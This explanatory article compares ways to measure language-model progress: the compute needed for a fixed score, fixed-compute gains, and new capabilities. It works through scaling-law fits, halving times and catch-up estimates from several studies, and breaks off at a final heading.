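# Measuring language-model progress by the compute needed for a fixed performance level, and by new capabilities

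## Two ways to measure progress in language models

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. People use it to answer questions, write code and solve problems. Researchers measure progress in language models either by how much less computation it takes to match what an earlier model achieved, or by what the best models can do that no earlier model could.

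Progress from 2019 to the start of 2026 can be measured in both ways. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, which scores 0.2565 on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The leaderboard of Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a free program for training small language models, lists a run from January 2026 that beat this score after about three hours on a single machine. That run used about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an estimate of 1.9 × 10²¹ for GPT-2, from the research institute Epoch AI, so reaching the same score now takes less than a fortieth of the computation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the same period leading AI systems reached gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest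 school-age mathematicians. No earlier system had reached that level. Neither the reduction in computation nor the new capability could be inferred from the other.

### Compute, loss and benchmarks

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until it predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations or FLOP, performed during training. A common rule of thumb, also used in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

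Running the finished model also takes computation, called inference compute. It matters more than it used to because newer models can work through many intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Bengio and colleagues credit this approach with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

The most direct score for a language model is its loss on text it was not trained on. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average, over the whole text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. For example, a loss of 3.28 is a perplexity of about 27, which means the model's uncertainty is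 on average equivalent to a choice among 27 equally likely tokens.

A model's loss is of little help in judging what anyone can do with the model. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish performance, a hard metric such as loss, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the real world. They write that performance improves smoothly, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. Researchers assess capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers.

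Any one benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI's much later models o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. Neither test would show the real difference between the two models. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models score close to the maximum. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years of release, and some within months.

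### One curve, read sideways or upwards

Suppose a developer trains a series of models with the same methods and more and more compute. The loss falls in a regular way, and a plot of performance against training compute is the scaling curve for those methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues start from a formula for it that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, since text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Benchmark scores rise with compute, usually along an S-shaped curve that is flat while the test is too hard, then steep, then flat again near the top.

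Better methods shift the curve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes an example from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. An innovation that doubles the value of compute lets a developer score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Reading the shift sideways means choosing a score and seeing how much less it costs.

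The innovation can also be measured by how much it raises the score at a fixed budget. In Amodei's example, spending ten times as much adds 20 points. If every doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, each adds about 6. The innovation has the same effect as doubling the budget, so a developer who still spends $10 million now gets 46% instead of 40%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues put both readings into one equation. With slightly different letters it is

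S = k ln F + b

where S is a model's capability score, F its training compute, k the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b the quality of the methods. Let b rise by an amount Δb over a year. A developer with the same compute as before gains Δb in capability. A developer who is content with last year's score can divide the compute by exp(Δb/k). Anyone who knows k can turn one figure into the other.

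That convenience depends on k staying the same and the old and new curves running parallel, which may not happen. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that some methods make the curve steeper, so the saving grows with training compute. These methods are called scale-dependent innovations.

### The three measures

The fixed-performance measure, also called measuring down, is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a performance level that some model has already reached. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues define one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute.

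The upward reading gives the fixed-compute measure, the rise in performance that developers obtain from the same amount of training compute.

The capability measure tracks the best that any model can do, regardless of how much compute its developer used. On the graph, each year's best model usually sits on a higher curve than its predecessor and much further to the right. The Olympiad result shows progress by this measure, and the GPT-2 result shows progress by the fixed-performance measure.

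Long before language models, computer scientists compared algorithms by the computing needed to reach a fixed result. Bixby timed successive versions of commercial optimisation software on the same hardware, and Grace (2013) compared gains from algorithms with gains from hardware in chess, Go and other fields. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied the approach to modern AI by counting the operations that successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012.

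### Compute as a common currency

How does ten percent more accuracy on a mathematics test compare with ten percent lower perplexity? Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, raise the question and answer it by translating both into training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to grow, without an innovation, to give the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

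1. Measure the performance *p* of a model with training compute *C* and without the innovation.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model with the same training compute and with the innovation.
3. Estimate the training compute *C′* at which the old method would reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

If the improved model performs as well as an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. Every model compared must have been trained with the best balance of model size and data, or part of the apparent gain comes only from correcting earlier waste. A gain of 5 on one benchmark also does not make an innovation as useful as five times the compute, because more training tends to help with nearly everything, while teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic.

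Step 3 is an example of measuring up, because it requires estimating how much compute the old method would need to match the new one, and often nobody has done a training run that large. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain in the other direction. They take the performance that the old method reaches with compute *C* and find the smaller amount of compute, *C*/*f*(*C*), that the new method needs to match it. The two definitions give the same number if the curves are parallel. Otherwise the gain depends on compute, as the notation *f*(*C*) indicates, and a figure measured at one scale holds only at that scale.

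Effective compute, which builds on the same idea, is training compute multiplied by software efficiency relative to a reference year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, with methods twice as efficient as those of the reference year, has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho (2026) describes a case where this calculation goes wrong. Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability. But if the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation does not let its developer train a better model with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

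### Halving times and yearly factors

Some researchers express the fixed-performance measure as a halving time and others as a yearly factor. If the compute needed for a given score halves every *T* months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) each year. A halving time of 8 months gives a yearly factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so reaching the same score a year later needs about 35% of the compute. A yearly factor of *F* corresponds to a halving time of 12 × ln 2 / ln *F* months, so a factor of 3 corresponds to about 7.6 months.

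| Halving time | Factor per year | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 2 | 32 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 181 |
| 6 months | 4 | 1,024 |
| 4 months | 8 | 32,768 |

Small differences in the left-hand column lead to large differences in the right-hand one. For example, eight months and six months give results that differ by a factor of more than five after five years.

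### Software, hardware and spending

Pilz and colleagues describe two steps that turn a developer's budget into model performance. The price and speed of chips determine how many operations a dollar buys, and the quality of the methods determines how much performance those operations yield. Progress can therefore come from better software, better hardware, or a larger budget.

Software progress covers better algorithms, better data and better training methods. Many researchers call it algorithmic progress, but Ho finds that name a bit misleading, because much of the improvement may come from data. Gains in software and hardware multiply. If software progress halved the compute needed for a given score every 12 months, and hardware progress halved the price of compute every 24 months, the dollar cost of that score would halve every 8 months, since 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8.

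Progress since GPT-2 looks much larger in dollars than in operations. Willison (2026) reproduces Karpathy's comparison, in which the cost of reaching GPT-2's performance fell roughly 600 times, from about $43,000 in 2019 to about $73 in January 2026. The number of operations fell only forty-odd times. Byrnes offers a rough guess at how the 600 might break down, with a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 8 from better data and 2.5 from code that makes fuller use of the chips. This is only a plausibility check, but the operation counts fit it fairly well. Algorithms and data together give a factor of 40, close to the fall in operations. Hardware and code give the remaining factor of 15, which is about what one would expect from operations becoming cheaper but not fewer.

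In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on a fixed machine with eight processors. *Aster*, a 2026 paper on an AI system of the same name, reports that the record fell from 45 minutes at the start to 95.2 seconds with the system's own entry. Because the machine stayed the same, the whole improvement came from software. However, a shorter time does not always mean less computation. Part of the last 1.6-second reduction came from loading data from memory more efficiently, which does not reduce the amount of arithmetic.

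The FLOP needed to reach a fixed performance level reflect improvements in methods, but not changes in chip prices or budgets. The cost in dollars reflects chip prices too. The capability measure mixes all three sources of progress, because the developers of the best models improve their methods, buy better chips and raise their spending at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about ten thousand times as much training compute as GPT-2 some four years earlier, and its methods were better too. Spending on inference also affects the capability measure, because a developer can raise a score on a hard benchmark by letting the same model compute for longer before it answers.

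## Why compute at a fixed score is easier to measure, and when the two measures disagree

Hernandez and Brown counted the operations that later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet's score, a target that already existed. Their copy of AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Anyone with the pictures could check whether a later model reached 79.1%.

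The measurement also took little extra work. A model that finishes training far above 79.1% passes that mark on the way, so the researchers only had to note when it did and count the operations up to that point. EfficientNet, the most efficient model they found, reached the mark after four passes through the training images. OpenAI notes in its summary of the study that every training run produces this kind of record anyway. Testing also takes less compute as methods improve, since a better method is by definition one that reaches the target with less.

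Compute is a convenient measure because it has a true zero and halving it means the same thing whatever the starting amount. Statisticians call this a ratio scale, and test scores rarely have one. Hernandez and Brown compare a rise in accuracy from 89% to 94% with one from 94.99% to 99.99%. Both are gains of five points, but the first removes fewer than half of the errors and the second removes all but about one in 500.

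Tests also saturate. Hernandez and Brown note that AI systems took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Researchers who track the best performance must then move to a harder test and find a way to join the new scores to the old ones, while those who track the compute needed for an old score can keep using the old test indefinitely.

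A new ability may not have a test. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contrasts familiar capabilities, which have established benchmarks and often improve predictably, with qualitatively new ones, which emerge from larger training runs in ways that are easy to miss. Until somebody notices such an ability and writes a test for it, there are no scores to plot.

### Measuring up

The compute-equivalent gain supplies the missing unit by expressing a gain in capability as an amount of compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, call this measuring efficiency "up" instead of down. In their example, measuring down gives the compute that 2025 methods save in matching 2015 AI systems, while measuring up gives the extra compute that 2015 methods would need to match 2025 systems. They raised the distinction because they think the researcher Tom Davidson, who relied mainly on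 downward measurements, allowed too little for new abilities when he estimated the returns to research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the upward figure is harder to obtain, because nobody has trained a model with the methods of 2015 and the compute of 2025, let alone a large multiple of it. Scher (2025) likewise notes in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that if somebody had massively scaled up the methods of 2012, researchers could now measure how much less compute the same result takes.

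It is also unclear what would count as using the old methods. Hernandez and Brown allow more compute, a larger model, the extra data it needs and some tuning, but no cleverer changes. They first considered asking what an elite team from 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped the idea because nobody can observe what would have happened. The closest substitute they could think of was to hire physicists and mathematicians who knew no modern machine learning and keep modern results from them, which would be very expensive.

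Even "some tuning" can take years. Researchers needed many years to work out how best to scale up the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how best to scale up LSTMs, an earlier design. If a scaled-up LSTM does badly, the cause may be the design or only the lack of research on scaling it.

In practice, researchers train a family of smaller models with the old methods, fit a scaling curve and extend it to the performance they want to match. This takes far less compute than a giant training run, but the estimate depends on the shape of the curve in a region where nobody has trained a model.

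Algorithms from 2020 would need more compute to match those from 2024, and algorithms from 2024 need less compute to match those from 2020. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Anson Ho asks whether the increase is larger or smaller than the decrease. He observes that people often treat the two as the same quantity, although they may differ, especially over a longer gap such as 2014 to 2024. There was not much reliable experimental evidence on this when he wrote.

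### Parallel, steeper and capped curves

Whether the two quantities differ depends on the shapes of the scaling curves. Suppose old methods score 10 × log₁₀(*C*/10²⁰) on some test, where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, so they score 40 with 10²⁴ FLOP. If new methods add five points at every level of compute, the curves are parallel, and the old methods need about 3.2 times as much compute as the new ones to reach any given score. This ratio is the same whether the target is the old methods' score or the new methods' score.

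Now suppose instead that the new methods score 12 × log₁₀(*C*/10²⁰). This curve is steeper, and the new methods score 48 with 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Score to match | Old methods need | New methods need | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10²² FLOP | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.2 |
| 40 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.6 |
| 48 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.3 |

The horizontal distance between the two curves is a factor of 10^(*S*/60) in compute at a score *S*, so the measured saving depends on the score chosen. At the old score of 40, the new methods need 4.6 times less compute. At the new score of 48, the old methods would need 6.3 times more. Both figures are correct because they compare the same curves at different scores. A researcher who picks an easier target of 20, perhaps because the budget allows only small models, finds a saving of only 2.2 times.

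If the new methods came a year after the old ones, the halving time for compute is about 11 months at a score of 20, 5.4 months at 40 and 4.5 months at 48. A halving time is therefore incomplete without the score, unless the curves are parallel. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that estimates for ImageNet made with Hernandez and Brown's method could vary by around a factor of ten, depending on the target accuracy. Early models can reach an easy target through more compute alone, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If the target is hard, those models might need almost any amount of compute, which makes algorithms seem responsible for nearly all the progress.

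Hernandez and Brown had worried about this themselves. They repeated their measurement at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 model, and got a halving time of 17 months, against 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy. The two times are close, as they would be if the curves were parallel. But this was a quick check at one further level, and Erdil and Besiroglu looked at a wider range of targets.

When the new methods have a steeper curve than the old ones, measured efficiency can rise even if research stops. Suppose developers go on using the same new methods with ten times more compute each year. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the new methods have a 6.3-fold advantage. A year later, at 10²⁵ FLOP, they score 60, which the old methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to reach, so the advantage is now tenfold and measured efficiency has risen by 58%.

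Gundlach and colleagues, whose retraining experiments suggest that some real curves differ in slope, make a similar calculation for actual methods. They take one fixed kind of Transformer and let its training compute grow as it has historically. Its measured efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to a plainer Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) accordingly estimates that efficiency doubles roughly every 13 months at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and warns that the figure would be different at another scale.

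The curves can also cross. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to two computer programs for the same task, one of which needs, say, 100 × *N* steps for *N* items and the other *N*². The first program is ten times slower with 10 items and a hundred times faster with 10,000. They also mention that Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature Transformer for images only as much compute as a neural network from 1989 had used, and it performed poorly. Someone who measured progress at the 1989 level could conclude that the Transformer was a step backwards.

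Finally, the old curve may level off. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to chess, where the former world champion Magnus Carlsen would never play as well as the best programs even if he studied for billions of years. If the old methods in the example can never score more than 45, measuring down from 40 still gives a ratio of 4.6, but measuring up to 48 gives infinity, because no amount of compute would be enough. The ratio also jumps abruptly, from 5.6 at a score of 45 to infinity just above it, although the new methods improve no faster there than anywhere else.

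It is hard to tell how often real methods have such a ceiling, and the chess analogy is weaker than it looks. A person who studies for longer is like a model of fixed size that trains on more data. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, more data shrinks only the term B/D^β. But a developer who scales up an old method also makes the model larger, which shrinks the term A/N^α too. As both terms approach zero, only E remains. Gundlach and colleagues treat E as a property of the text that is the same for every method. If the old and new methods both follow curves of this form, the old ones can match any loss that the new ones reach, though they may need an absurd amount of compute.

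A method has a real ceiling only if it leaves out something essential. For example, a program that predicts each word only from the two words before it can never follow a plot, however many novels it learns from.

The fixed-performance measure can also overstate progress in what the best models can do, when a new method works only up to a certain level of performance. Distillation is an obvious example. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a small model that learned from the answers of larger ones and roughly matched ChatGPT in many areas with about a tenth of the training compute. This is about a tenfold reduction in the compute needed for that level of performance, but it doesn't improve on the best existing model.

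### Can every new ability count as a saving?

One argument against measuring new abilities separately is that, if the old methods would have produced an ability with enough compute, the new methods have only reduced the compute needed. Hernandez and Brown partly take this view. They suggest that scaling up DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, until it could play the board game Go as well as AlphaGo, a far stronger program from a few years later, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. In its summary of their study, OpenAI describes how a breakthrough can turn a totally infeasible compute requirement into one that is merely high.

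The argument works well when both models being compared already exist. In one technique that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a model proposes 100 solutions to a mathematical word problem, a second model rates them, and the system submits the highest-rated one. A model with 6 billion parameters using this technique did better than a model without it that had 175 billion parameters and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The technique was therefore worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute on that test. This comparison required no extrapolation, because someone had already trained the larger model.

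A short extrapolation is also reasonable. In the invented example, anyone who has measured the old curve from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP needs to extend it by a factor of only 6.3 to reach a score of 48. The curve might bend over that range, but probably not by much.

Extrapolations quickly become unreliable as they get longer. Davidson and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a question-answering test. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, with an estimated ten times the training compute. LATS, a technique in which a model searches through alternative courses of action, scored 39 points more than a simpler technique. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, LATS is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because the line is fitted to only two models. A gap of 20 points between those models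 would have given a factor of about 90, and a gap of 10 points would have given nearly 8,000.

The same paper gives a far larger estimate for Minerva, a language model that Google researchers trained further on scientific papers and had answer each question many times, submitting its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues calculate that the two techniques together were equivalent to a 1,200,000-fold increase in compute on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but only a 6-fold increase on GSM8k, an easier set. They regard some of these estimates as implausibly high and suspect that the straight line they fitted does not describe the real curve. The MATH estimate is probably so high because ordinary models improved so slowly on that test that even a moderate gain in score corresponds to an enormous increase in compute. A direct comparison between existing models supports only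 the weaker claim that the extra training alone was equivalent to a more than 67-fold increase in compute on MATH.

When all the old models score zero, the calculation fails. The fitted line is flat, which implies that the old methods would need infinite compute to match any improvement. The test may have been too hard to register their progress, and an easier test of the same skill might give an ordinary finite number. An infinite result is therefore evidence that the old methods had reached their limit only if there is a separate reason to think they have one.

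Hernandez and Brown point out that, far enough in the past, the only way to solve many problems was to search through every possible answer. Any modern method is astronomically more efficient than that, but they doubt that such a number has much meaning. Whether the factor is a trillion or a quadrillion, nobody could have solved the problem the old way, so the difference doesn't help a forecaster. They recommend looking at the whole scaling curve instead.

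Sometimes the best available measure of a speed-up is a lower limit. In Bixby's comparison of optimisation software on 1,892 problems, older programs could not always find the best solution. Each program had up to 30,000 seconds per problem, a little over eight hours, and Bixby recorded 30,000 seconds if it failed. As Hernandez and Brown note, this makes the older programs look faster than they were, so the measured speed-up is too small. But the figure is finite and has a clearer meaning than one based on a guess at how long the older programs would have run.

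Hernandez and Brown believed that their measure missed the larger part of progress. Their count starts with AlexNet, so it excludes the advance AlexNet itself made by doing something no earlier system had done. They suggested that new capabilities might represent a further factor of 100 or more in efficiency. They based this judgement on cases like Go and did not try to measure it.

### Easy to define, hard to know precisely

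The compute needed to reach a fixed score is clearly defined but can still be hard to measure precisely. Hernandez and Brown trained most of their models themselves and counted the operations, yet their results depended considerably on small decisions. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through the data and needed 28 more to reach 79.1%. If its original developers had stopped after 62, the 44-fold saving would have been 30-fold. Smoother adjustment of the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which training changes a model's parameters, often raised the measured efficiency of later models by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

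Studies of language models usually start from worse data. Researchers often have to estimate how much compute a company used and choose a test with scores for both old and new models. They also tend to assume that the curves are parallel. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, which they made because they had too little data to check whether savings grow with scale. The amount of compute can also be ambiguous. When a small model has learned from a larger one, researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, as Ho points out in his article for Epoch AI.

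Ho finds that published estimates of the yearly saving in compute, with their margins of error, range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Scher calls this kind of progress directly measurable because measuring it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Even so, his forecast for the following year is a 20-fold saving, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

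People can at least reduce these errors. Someone who doubts that EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet can train both models and count the operations each needs to reach 79.1% accuracy. But checking the factor of 1,200,000 for Minerva would require training an ordinary model with more than a million times as much compute.

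## Trends in training compute across released models

Most estimates of software progress use models that developers had already released for other reasons. Researchers collect each model's training compute, score and release date, then calculate how fast the compute needed for a given score has fallen. This costs far less than retraining old models. But developers decide how much compute to use, what data to train on and which models to publish, and those decisions affect the estimate.

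To estimate software progress, researchers either fit a scaling law in which methods improve over time, or draw a line through the models that reach a given score with the least compute. Both approaches define software progress as the part of the improvement that extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the way economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. If researchers fail to count some of the compute, its effect is wrongly counted as software progress.

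### A scaling law with a time term

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let every parameter and every token become more valuable each year. This multiplies the two shrinking terms by factors that decline with the year *Y*, counted from a reference year *Y*₀:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Models trained later reach a lower loss with the same number of parameters and the same amount of data. The exponents α and β describe how fast loss falls with model size and data, and *a* and *b* describe how fast it falls with time. The passage of time lowers loss as much as doubling the parameters every (α/a) ln 2 years and doubling the tokens every (β/b) ln 2 years. Since compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, the two growth rates add. If the doubling time were 30 months for parameters and 10 months for tokens, the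 compute needed for a given loss would halve every 7.5 months, because 1/30 + 1/10 = 1/7.5.

The researchers gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. The scores were perplexities on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. About 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the data the equation needs. The researchers used at most three models from any one paper, since models from the same paper tend to share methods. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

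This design avoids having to choose a target score, a choice that can change the result tenfold. Ho explains in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that the fitted law in effect averages over many targets. However, the design needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

The data also make it hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of scale, because newer models are usually larger. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the equation only to non-Transformer models, which removed nearly half of the data, the halving time was 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. Because the interval includes negative values, this fit does not establish that there was progress. The full trend implies that the compute needed for a fixed performance level fell about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but no pair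 of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold reduction.

The version published at NeurIPS later in 2024 still has a halving time of about 8 months, but its abstract gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The interval is wider mostly because the first version took its headline estimate from the preferred equation alone, while the conference paper pools the results of many versions of the equation. Its interval therefore includes uncertainty about which equation is right as well as noise in the data. The preferred equation alone now gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho also mentions updated data, and a bug in the code that made little difference. The researchers doubt the fast end of the range, reasonably, because a halving time of two months would mean that the compute needed falls 64-fold every year.

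### Lines through the cheapest models

Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers models from 2023 to 2025 and needs no scaling law. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and the compute figures from Epoch AI's database. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Set thresholds at 5, 10, 15 points and so on, up to 65.
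2. For each threshold, list the models that score at least that much, in order of release.
3. Keep only the models that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope gives the yearly saving.

The results vary enormously from one threshold to the next.

| Score of at least | Yearly saving in compute | Models on the line | Period |
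|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.7-fold | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 |
| 20 | 8.6-fold | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| 25 | 210-fold | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 |
| 40 | 16.5-fold | 6 | January to September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000-fold | 6 | February to September 2025 |
| 50 | 2.1-fold | 2 | August to September 2025 |

The median slope corresponds to a 16-fold reduction in training compute per year. Scher also calculated a weighted average of 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. He chose the weights by judgement and gave none to thresholds of 50 and above. Excluding the threshold of 45 lowers this average to about 25-fold with the same weights.

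The line for 45 points starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 points and, by Epoch AI's estimate, had used far less training compute. The gap reflects a difference between the two companies, not a tenfold gain in training efficiency within a week. Because the releases were so close together, converting the gap to a yearly rate gives an absurdly large figure. Ho gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 5¹²-fold, or about 240 million-fold, reduction per year.

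One reader objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, which would make any later model look efficient by comparison. Scher had already recalculated the slopes leaving out one model at a time, and found that Llama was not the most influential model even at the one threshold where it mattered. When Scher then removed both models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader withdrew the claim, but said this was still a large change for removing two models, and suggested separate estimates for catching up with wasteful developers and with efficient ones.

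That suggestion seems right, because a single average describes neither case. In practice, Scher and the critic did not disagree by much. Scher forecast a 20-fold saving for the following year, and the critic forecast about 13-fold.

Errors in the compute figures affect this design more than they affect a fitted law, because a model whose compute is understated in the database goes straight onto the line, while one whose compute is overstated usually drops out. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold per year because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models.

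### Developers of unequal skill

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' equation assumes that all developers' methods are equally good at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds this hard to believe, since it would mean that Anthropic's methods were no better than a university's. Differences in quality affect the estimates mainly if they are related to compute, and they may be, because a company can see from small experiments how good its methods are before it decides how much to scale them up.

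Whitfill works through a simplified case in which only the amount of data matters. The rate of progress is then *b*/β, the effect of time divided by the effect of data. If the companies with the most data also have the best methods, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole gain to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. The opposite could also happen. A company with much better methods might stop at a modest amount of data because it is already ahead, which would make the estimate of β too low and the estimated rate of progress too high.

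Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on an assumption about how much companies differ, which nobody has measured.

There is some evidence for the second case. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the fit by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues overstated the rate of progress ninefold. The compute needed for a fixed performance level would then fall by about 11% a year, halving every six years instead of every eight months. Ho calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

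The ninefold figure is probably too high. The experiments measured how fast the loss approaches its floor, E, while the fit usually leaves E out. When E makes up much of the loss, a given improvement is a smaller fraction of the total, so β comes out lower even if companies do not differ. The time rate *b* shrinks for the same reason, so the ratio of the two need not change much. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that including E made no practical difference to their halving times. Whitfill also calls the ninefold figure a first pass, because the two studies could disagree for many other reasons. The general criticism still applies to nearly every estimate from released models.

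A newer study allows for differences between developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

where *y* is the score as a fraction, *C* the training compute, δ an effect of the release period, ν an effect of the developer, and ε whatever remains for the individual model. The left-hand side turns the S-shaped curve of benchmark scores into a straight line. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to it. Models from July 2024 onwards gain 0.69 over models released before October 2023. Progress shared by all developers was therefore worth a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, in compute. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that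 is about 3.5-fold per year, not far from the estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. Models from the intervening period already show a gain of 0.70, so the fit shows no further shared progress after mid-2024. For the ten major developers alone, the gain is about 2.2-fold instead of 7.5-fold and is not statistically significant.

Differences between developers were larger than the progress they shared. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Even after they allowed for developer and date, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. Because efficiency varies so much, a line through the models that used the least compute can fall steeply whenever an unusually efficient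 developer releases a small model. In the same data, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

The training compute of the best-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, and Mertens and colleagues find that this growth alone can account for the whole rise in the best score. The compute figures for the largest proprietary models are rough outside estimates, but leaving those models out did not change the conclusion. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through many steps before they answer.

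### What else looks like progress

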